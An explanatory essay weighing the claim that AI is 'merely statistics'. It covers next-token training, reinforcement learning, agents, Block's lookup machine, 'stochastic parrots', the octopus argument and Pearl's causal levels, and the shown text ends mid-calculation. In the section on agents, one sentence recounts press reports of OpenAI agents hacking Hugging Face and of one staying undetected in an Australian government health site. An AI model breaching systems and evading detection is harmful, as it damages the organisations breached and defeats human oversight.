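# Is current AI merely statistics and computing power, and can it change society drastically?

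## The claim, the argument behind it, and the systems it describes

Most products that companies now sell as artificial intelligence (AI) are built around a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. People disagree about how far such systems will change work, the economy and public institutions. One common view is that AI is merely statistics and a great deal of computing power, so talk of drastic change must be hype.

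People often make the claim casually. The blogger Martin (2026), in *The Convincing Machine*, recalls explaining to a student how a machine-learning program furnished apartments from their floor plans. The disappointed student answered, "But that's just statistics". The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities* (2026), puts the point more sharply, saying that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data, has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) argues that more computing power "makes no difference" because code and intelligence belong to different categories. *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), in the opinion magazine spiked, argues that words such as "thinks" and "learns" make computation sound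 like human thought and contribute to the panic over AI.

Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a post on an economics blog, gives the fullest version of this argument. It responds to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who had predicted that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. The post calls language models "econometrics in disguise". A regression, the economist's standard tool, estimates the most likely value of one quantity given some others, and a language model estimates the most likely next word given some words. The post concludes from this that the output must resemble an average of the training data, that language models can't think abstractly, and that AI will bring real gains but no new industrial revolution. *Russell's Teapot*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking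 (INET), similarly argues that because the models are "predictive pattern matchers", their effect on productivity will be small.

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Current AI is statistical learning plus computing power. (Statistical learning means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that it fits regularities in data, instead of writing its rules by hand.)
2. A system of that kind can only recombine patterns from its data, so it cannot reason or find anything new.
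3. Drastic change in society needs more than recombining patterns.

Conclusion: AI will not change society drastically.

People usually state only the first premise and the conclusion, although the conclusion depends on the two premises in between. We cannot infer the size of a system's effects merely from the fact that it learned from data. Market Monetarist is unusually open about the intermediate premises. The post asserts that models cannot depart from the average "by definition", and it offers a version of the third premise: the first 90 to 95 per cent of many tasks is routine work that AI can do more cheaply and quickly, but the last 5 to 10 per cent is what matters. A reader could accept those figures and draw the opposite conclusion, because software that took over nine tenths of many office tasks would change many jobs, regardless of who did the rest.

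The second premise also has to be a strong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, separates two ways of arguing from how a model works to what it lacks. A superfluity argument is that next-token prediction already explains the output, so nobody needs to credit the model with beliefs as well. An exclusion argument is the stronger claim that some fact about the mechanism makes the capacity impossible, for instance that only a body can feel pain and matrix multiplication has no body. The case against drastic change needs an exclusion argument, because even a good superfluity argument leaves the output just as useful. A company that buys a working program has little reason to care whether the model held beliefs while writing it.

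Some people accept much of the argument's premises but reject its conclusion. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", still regards them as "only manipulating linguistic form". Yet Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes translators whose work dried up in the excitement around ChatGPT and who now get offers to correct machine output for less pay. The economist Daron Acemoglu suspects that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, but he calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" in the debate reproduced by Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

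Other sources forecast modest effects on economic grounds, and their arguments could be right even if every premise about statistics were wrong. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) doubts a growth miracle because growth depends on meeting people's needs and wants, and few economists have asked which needs generative AI will meet. Market Monetarist and INET add arguments about energy costs, slow adoption and the finances of AI companies.

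### From text to a trained model

The second premise is about what a certain kind of machine can do, so it helps to know how developers build one. Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common scheme keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Developers use word pieces because a vocabulary of whole words would lack any word missing from the training text, and splitting text into single letters would produce very long sequences.

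The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Older language models got these numbers by counting. To estimate how likely "sat" is after "cat", a program divides the number of times "cat sat" occurs in a collection of text by the number of times "cat" occurs. Counting stops working as the sequences get longer. Schüle (2024) points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, modelling ten words in a row could take 10⁵⁰ separate numbers. Most of those sequences never occur anywhere, so counting models typically looked back only about three words.

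Current models use a neural network instead of the table of counts. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its parameters, also called weights. Even a small model may have 4 billion of them. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adjusts these lists based on the surrounding tokens, so that "play" in "the children play" gets a different representation from "play" in "theatrical play". The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it can do this even after a passage that nobody has written before.

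Training sets the parameters. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of real text and must give high probability to the token that follows. Nobody has to label the data, since the text already contains the correct token. Schüle's examples show the range of knowledge this task can involve: "mat" follows "the cat sat on the", "Paris" follows a question about the capital of France, and "loutre de mer" follows a request to translate "sea otter" into French. A network that predicts all of these well must hold some information about geography and about French.

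A number called the loss measures each error. The general formula, cross-entropy, takes every token in the vocabulary, multiplies *y* by the logarithm of *p*, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Here *p* is the model's probability for the token, and *y* is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves

loss = −ln *p*(correct token).

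Suppose the correct token is "mat". If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the model gave it 0.05, the loss is 3.00, the same as for a guess among 20 equally likely tokens. If the model gave it a probability of 1, the loss is 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses along a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making real text more probable. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out which way to shift every parameter to reduce the loss, and shifts it slightly. The loss depends only on the probability the correct token received, not on how the network arrived at it.

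Repeating this step often enough takes a lot of hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model its compute, which is what "computing power" refers to in the everyday claim.

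To write text, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The rule can always pick the most likely token or sometimes pick less likely ones, which is relevant to the claim that models can only produce an average. Lin (2026) disputes that claim in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, arguing that a model learns a whole range of continuations for each context, and that bland answers usually reflect the settings and further training that a company chose for its product.

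### Rewards, reasoning and tools

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the same parameters further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Scores may reflect which of several answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result.

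*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), for example, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to direct a robot by writing short pieces of code. Each round of training drew 16 tasks, ran the model 8 times on each, and scored each of the 128 attempts relative to the average for its group of 8. If two of the eight succeed, they score above the average and the six failures score below it. The update then makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight do equally well, there is no difference to learn from. This stage used no human demonstrations.

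In the robot experiment, the model still learns from data and produces one token at a time. But training makes a token more likely because it was part of an attempt that worked, rather than because a person once wrote it in that place, as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is also the main way developers produce reasoning models, which are language models that write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain uses more compute on the question and gives the model somewhere to keep partial results. The reward also affects how the model learns to write these steps. In the robot experiment, the update covered every token the model had generated, both reasoning and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to further training after pretraining and to extra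 compute at the time of use, and less to model size alone. This does not fit well with Market Monetarist's account, which attributes the advances since 2022 mainly to more data, more parameters and better fine-tuning on human feedback.

A model by itself only returns text. To build an agent, a system that takes actions and responds to their results, developers wrap the model in ordinary code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles the model's input and reads its output. When the output contains a command, such as to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times without a person stepping in.

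Tools alone can change what a system achieves. Lin cites an experiment in which search results raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent. GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The GPT-4 result is the cleaner evidence because it compares the same model with and without search results. Both results come from systems that are old by now, but they show a gap in the second premise, because a limit found in a bare next-token predictor may not hold for an agent built on that predictor.

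In late 2026 agents write and run software, browse the web, and assist in medicine, trading, flight operations and scientific research, among other uses that van Duijn and colleagues cover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls robots in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, and systems that include language models have produced new mathematics. Agents have also done damage. According to press reports recounted by spiked, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, and one got into an Australian government health website and stayed there undetected for months. Use is wide but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI has spread faster than many earlier technologies in some places, with large differences between countries. Market Monetarist cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published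 in February 2026, which found that 69 per cent of firms used at least one AI technology. The average executive spent an hour and a half a week on AI, and 28 per cent of executives did not use it at all. INET reports figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the tasks involved in around 40 per cent of American occupations barely appeared in the data on AI use.

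## What "merely statistics" can mean

The argument's first premise, that current AI is statistical learning plus computing power, is hard to dispute only while its meaning is vague. It could describe the task on which developers train a model, the mechanism inside the model, or the form of its output. The word "merely" adds the judgement that the system is a lower class of thing than a mind. A person can be right about the training task and badly wrong about the mechanism, so each reading needs a separate test.

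### The training task

"It predicts the next token" describes pretraining accurately but later training only incompletely. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a magazine article, objects to the slogan for this reason and adds that the phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from a time when this later training was at an early stage. Lin points out that each call to the model within an agent is still a next-token prediction, although it now selects actions.

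The training task explains some of a model's faults. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, so a model can give a popular falsehood a higher probability than an obscure fact. But the task leaves open how the model makes its predictions, because the loss depends only on the probability it gave the right token. Similarly, a student whose only exam was to supply the missing last lines of proofs could either memorise proofs or learn mathematics. Either method could earn a good mark on familiar proofs, so an examiner could tell which the student had used only by setting unfamiliar proofs, where memorising wouldn't help.

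*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet those brains now do algebra. It concludes that we should ask which kinds of optimisation can produce reasoning, since some kind of optimisation produced every reasoner that we know of. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the training task alone that AI can't reason, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction can produce reasoning.

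### A table of word counts

People who call language models statistical often picture a table recording which words follow which. Older counting models, called n-gram models, did work that way (an n-gram is a run of *n* words). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes one for English with 1.8 trillion n-grams, built to help with machine translation. Its scores on 1,797 test translations from Arabic rose steadily as its developers added training text. N-gram models were mostly used to choose among candidate sentences that a translation or speech-recognition program had proposed.

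If a current language model were a very large table of this kind, almost all of its entries would be empty. A table of all five-word runs over a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000⁵ entries, or about 3 × 10²³. A large training set holds roughly 10¹³ tokens, so it contains at most about that many different five-word runs. That leaves about 30 billion empty entries for every one with a count.

The comparison looks stronger than it is because most of the empty entries are gibberish like "of of the of of", but the gap remains if we count only sensible sentences. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Ten trillion words have room for 5 × 10¹¹ sentences of that length, which is at most one in 2,000 of the sensible ones.

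The model also has too little storage to hold all its training text word for word. Recording one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, and a parameter commonly takes 16 bits as well. A model with 4 billion parameters could therefore hold about 4 billion tokens, or one in 2,500 of those in the training text. Ordinary compression would let it hold several times more, but nowhere near 2,500 times more. The model has to compress its training text, and interpolate when given a passage that wasn't in it.

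The arithmetic doesn't show whether the interpolation is any good. N-gram programs also had to guess at runs of words they had never counted, usually by falling back on shorter ones, and their guesses were often poor. The arithmetic doesn't rule out copying either. Lin notes that models reproduce parts of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages, although most of their output recombines patterns from many sources.

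### Block's machine

Block's paper describes a machine that really is a table. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one party's replies are sensible. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes came from one of the programmers.

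Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This supports the sceptic's case, because it means good answers alone don't prove that the system is thinking.

The machine is a poor model of a language model, however. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, and with 10¹⁵ sensible sentences to choose from each time, the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block's argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. He writes that the machine is meant to "substitute memory for intelligence", but a program that fits on a few chips can't do that because it has too little memory to store such a list. Block also says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not just its builders'.

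Other philosophers dispute Block's argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, denies that the machine lacks intelligence. He imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up each pattern of sensory signals in an enormous set of spreadsheets, sends the listed signals to the muscles, and opens the next sheet. In his view, a system whose outputs depended on its inputs in the same way as a brain's would have the same beliefs and thoughts, whatever happened in between. Pelczar acknowledges that this is a minority position, and most people will find Block's intuition easier to share.

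Which of them is right hardly matters for a forecast about society. Block's machine is defined to converse as sensibly as a person, so if someone could build it, an employer could put it on a help desk whether or not it is intelligent.

### Probabilities as output

A language model outputs a set of probabilities, but we cannot infer much from this about how the model calculated them. A weather service may forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain by solving physical equations for the atmosphere, and a farmer may give the same figure by counting wet days in past Octobers.

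*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes a more careful argument, based on the form of the output. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text in its context window (the stretch of text it can process at once). Højer describes the model as a Markov kernel, κ, a function that takes a context *x* and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The kernel is implicit because the model computes the probabilities for each context from its parameters when needed, rather than storing them all in a table.

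Højer then offers two measures of how closely such a kernel follows logic:

- For any rewording *t* that leaves the logic unchanged, the distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) is at most ε.
- Whenever *y* follows from *x* by a given rule, κ(*y* | *x*) is at least 1 − δ.

The distance here is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, ignoring signs. Suppose a model is given "Anna has 3 apples and buys 2 more. She now has" and assigns "5" a probability of 0.97. When the sentence is about Omar and pears, it assigns "5" a probability of 0.90. In both cases, the remaining probability goes to "6". The distance is 0.07, so ε is at least 0.07, and δ is at least 0.10. A perfectly logical system would have zero for both.

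Training doesn't enforce either condition. It fits the model to data, so on Højer's account any logic the model shows is a regularity learned from it, and nothing guarantees that it will hold in the next case. He prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, and to keep "reasoning" for thinking that is logical and systematic.

The Markov description can't rule out reasoning by itself, because any computer with a finite memory is also a Markov chain, one in which every probability is 0 or 1, and such a computer can run a program that checks proofs line by line. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows how large a language model's full table is. With *T* tokens in the vocabulary and a window of *K* tokens, the part covering full windows has *T*ᴷ rows and *T*ᴷ columns. For 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, which is short by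 current standards, that is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. The "current state" includes every token in the window, so the chain can take account of a premise stated 900 tokens earlier.

This objection doesn't refute Højer's point about the missing guarantee, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model without checking its work. But researchers can measure ε and δ, and both could be small. People lack this guarantee too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work on the principle of invariance Højer cites, showed that people's choices change with the wording of a problem. And on Højer's terms, a model with ε and δ near zero would still only be doing inference, so the word "inference" doesn't tell us what models can do.

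A model can be statistical and still be hard to understand. Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the label "statistical" in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) because a model's abilities depend heavily on its data and it generates text partly at random. This randomness lets a developer steer the choice of tokens by a hidden pseudorandom pattern, which a statistical test can later detect to show that a machine wrote the text.

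Yet Su expects the models to remain black boxes. Their billions of parameters interact, and several different designs and training algorithms work well, so there is no single correct design from which to derive a model's behaviour as a physicist derives an orbit. He compares the situation to neuroscience, where researchers rely on statistics because they don't fully know the mechanism. Su may be too pessimistic, since researchers have traced some of the circuits inside trained networks. Still, his account fits badly with Market Monetarist's description of language models as "econometrics in disguise", because nobody can interpret a language model's parameters the way an economist can read a regression coefficient as, say, the rise in wages that goes with another year of schooling.

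### Stochastic parrots

"Stochastic parrot" is the best-known phrase for the view that AI is merely statistics. It comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, much of which is about other problems, including the energy and money that ever larger models consume, the biases in text from the web, and the failure to document that text. They defined a language model narrowly, as a system trained to predict strings of text. They also described the move from n-grams to neural networks, and noted that the newer models could summarise text and answer questions after very little retraining.

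Later, the paper famously defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that the part about stitching fits an n-gram program better than a neural network.

According to the paper's passage on meaning, a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜*. He is broadly sympathetic, but he finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because a whole industry works to adjust the text to suit an imagined reader. *on flocks*, another post on the same blog, moves away from the parrot comparison for agents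 and suggests "stochastic flocks" instead.

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the phrase in 2026. Both say it described text generators, not all AI. In a blog post, Mitchell separates language models from the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and presents the phrase partly as a warning against seeing a human mind behind fluent text. Bender says the phrase is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis, and rejects the "just" that people often put before it. If she is right, the phrase is not evidence that AI will have small effects.

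Bender's other writing is less guarded. Her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, as quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, calls the models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", which sounds much like saying they are "just" autocomplete. Her encyclopedia article also offers the hypothesis that when a model seems to reason, it is modelling the distribution of word forms, and the people testing it mistake this for reasoning. She argues that claims about capabilities remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces correct outputs. That demand is reasonable when someone claims that a model reasons, but too strict when the claim is that a model is useful, since doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good theory of how they work.

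*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make under the parrot label, and gives a verdict on each.

| Version | Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models are chains of statistics about tokens | Dead | Networks build internal representations that frequency tables lack |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent skill is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Models now do expert-level work in abstract fields such as mathematics |
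| Unreasoning | They have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | They generalise more and more reliably |
| Frozen | They can't really update beliefs, since their weights are fixed | Dead | They use new information in their input and in external storage |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Ill | Reasoning models and agents pursue intermediate goals |
| Social-normative | Nobody can hold them accountable for what they assert | Caged and unkillable | Society decides whom to hold accountable |
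| Spiritual | They lack a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable | No demonstration of ability could count against it |

The post argues that the shared slogan creates a "conflationary alliance" (Andrew Critch's term), in which people use the same words to mean different things. A critic who loses the argument about brittleness can move on to accountability without seeming to change position.

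The claims also have very different consequences for a forecast. If models' skills were brittle, models would fail on unfamiliar tasks, and their economic effect would shrink. If a model has no goals of its own, a user can give it one. Having no soul wouldn't change its output. If it can't take responsibility for what it asserts, a hospital or a court may need a person to sign off on its work, which would slow adoption without making the work worse.

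The verdicts are debatable. The post rejects the Markovian version too quickly, since language models are Markovian by Højer's formal definition. It is right, though, that they are not tables of token frequencies. The list also leaves out the familiar claim that words learned from text alone never connect to things in the world, which Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated with an octopus eavesdropping on human conversations.

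### "Brains are just neurons"

A common reply is that the word "merely" could be applied to people too. A brain consists of neurons, and a neuron does little more than collect signals and fire. If describing a system's simple parts were enough to show that it isn't intelligent, people wouldn't be intelligent either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted a version of this argument in 2022, which Bender quotes: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

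The reply refutes only the inference that a system made of simple parts must be limited in what it can do. Brains are a counterexample. But the reply doesn't show that language models can do what brains do, since a bucket of sand is also made of simple parts. It also doesn't show that people produce sentences the way a model does, which Altman suggested in his tweet.

Bender answers that tweet with a history of metaphors. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer in the nineteenth century compared the brain to a piano, and later writers used telecommunications wiring. The computer is the latest such metaphor, so we shouldn't assume that brains process information as computers do. This is a fair objection to Altman's version, but the modest version doesn't depend on brains working like computers. It requires only that neurons are simple and that people think.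 In lecture slides, Bender (2026) also objects on moral grounds to comparing language models with Deafblind people, which she says dehumanises the people by likening them to something patently not human. That is a reason to avoid the comparison, but it has no bearing on whether simple parts can add up to a capable whole.

Block considers what he would say if people turned out to work like his table machine. He compares this to asking atheists what would follow if they themselves were God. They can grant that God would then exist and still be atheists. Block thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against a lookup table in the head, and he sees a "vast gap" between being more mechanical than people like to think and being a lookup table. Language models could fall anywhere in that gap, and only experiments on them can show where.

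Block thinks the material a system is made of may matter for sentience. In a 2022 tweet that Pelczar quotes, Block points out that the only systems we are sure are sentient run mainly on electrochemical signals, and says it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. He may be right, and a model running on silicon chips may feel nothing, but it could still do a company's accounts.

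## Two arguments that learning from data has limits in principle

The case against drastic change depends on showing that a system that learns from data must lack some important ability, however large it becomes. Two careful arguments have been made for such a limit. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller argue that a learner can't work out what words mean from text alone. Judea Pearl argues that records of what happened don't contain enough information to determine what would happen if someone acted differently. In both arguments, the limit comes from information missing from the data, so a bigger model or more data of the same kind would not remove it.

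### The argument from meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write meaning as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. For example, someone understands "Open the window!" when they work out which window the speaker wants open.

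The argument then has three steps.

1. Meaning connects forms to things that aren't language.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't carry enough information to recover the connection.

They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Their thought experiment is meant to illustrate the third step. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

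The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can't build the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

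Bender and Koller tested the bear scenario on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One of its continuations advised the victim to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the addition problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

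That prediction was wrong. Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) already cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems, and current models have no trouble adding three and five. Chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, because many people have written such advice.

The arithmetic failure is more instructive. Number words get most of their meaning from their relations to other number words, and text is full of those relations. Bender and Koller nearly conceded this when they discussed computer code. They had argued that a model trained only on Java programs could never learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could learn the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developer had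 equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. A sum in a schoolbook similarly shows what "plus" should give for particular numbers. If such examples count as a link to something outside language, ordinary text contains many of them, and the third step is too strong.

They also argued that no amount of text would be enough, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise, but neural networks also generalise to messages that were not in their training data.

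Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't find a coconut, but deny that this leaves it with no meaning at all. They dispute the first step of the argument. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning, although neither refers to an object. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, too small to see, or only online, and we would recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them so that a letter gets delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, as "stamp" relates to payment, letters and delivery. Text carries traces of those relations because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

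They also cite experiments in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, roughly which colours lie close to which. Given a few examples that tied words to actual colours, language models could match their own arrangement of colours to the real one. If that holds more widely, somebody would need to show the octopus only a few objects. The evidence is weaker for meaning in general than for colour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inferences between concepts, which a map of similarities doesn't establish.

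Philosophers have a separate reply, about how words come to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. His word refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would have said nothing about anyone, because they have no such link. A language model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's sentence, so the model may receive more than the bare forms of words.

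Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the required sense, and whether it can have even a minimal intention to use words as others do. They also point out that their question, whether a model's words *have* a link to things, is narrower than Bender and Koller's, which is whether a model can *learn* that link. For example, Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke couldn't pick him out in a photograph.

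Even a very simple program can produce words that refer in this way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a program that draws single words at random from a text produces words with a borrowed meaning, as a photocopier does. Such a program can do almost nothing, so if the paper is right, we can learn almost nothing about a program's ability from the fact that its words refer to things.

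#### Images and feedback

The second step of the argument fits few current products, because developers now train models on images and feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller allowed for this in 2020, writing that a system could conceivably learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Captioned photographs, for example, can link the word "dog" to dogs. Bender and Koller imagined a model that lacked this link because it was trained on English text and a separate, unconnected set of photographs, and they said it would be unfair to test it by asking how many dogs in a picture were jumping.

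*LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a short essay, argues that reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback, trains them towards goals, lets them find sequences of actions that were not in their training text, and grounds them through the consequences of their actions. It reports that reinforcement learning took up half of the computing power used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It also acknowledges that language models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

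Schüle takes the opposite view, that training on human feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core grasp of word meaning largely unchanged. This is plausible for the light adjustments to tone and content that he had in mind in 2024, but less so for training that uses half the computing power. The source of the feedback matters more. If a model writes a program and it crashes, that result depends on what the code really does, whereas a person can rate an answer about coconuts according to what they like, without examining a coconut.

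Bender still presents the octopus argument in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, and insists that "the meaning is not in the text". She describes communication as a joint activity in which people work out each other's intentions. In one of her examples, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B recommends taking the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." By this standard, a captioned photograph only partly answers her argument, because it can connect the word "umbrella" with what an umbrella looks like, but not with what B was trying to tell A.

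Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether text alone could give a model any real understanding of language. They also report computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that people should settle the question by studying what is inside the models, rather than by thought experiments alone.

### The argument from causation

Pearl's argument needs no theory of meaning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), he sorts questions into three levels:

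- Association, P(*y* | *x*): how likely is *y*, given that we observe *x*? A shop's records can show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss.
- Intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)): how likely is *y* if we make *x* happen? The shop may want to know what would happen if it doubled the price.
- Counterfactuals, P(*yₓ* | *x′*, *y′*): how likely is it that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x′* and *y′* actually happened? Someone whose headache has gone may ask whether it would have gone without the aspirin.

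Nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower one. Pearl put nearly all machine learning at the lowest level, next to textbook "curve-fitting", which means drawing a line through a set of points. Developers objected that deep learning systems are trained for subtler goals than a close fit. Pearl replied that the goal makes no difference as long as the system only optimises some property of the observed data.

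In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with mild cases of a disease and half with severe ones. Its doctors gave a drug mostly to the patients with mild cases.

| | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 320 of 400 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Did not take it | 90 of 100 (90%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

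The drug lowered the recovery rate by ten points among mild cases and by ten points among severe ones. Overall, though, 70 per cent of patients who took it recovered, against 50 per cent of those who didn't, because the patients who took it were less ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. A program that learned only from the last column would predict recoveries well, but it would recommend the drug.

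To find the effect of giving everyone the drug, Pearl's method takes the recovery rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that severity is among all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65

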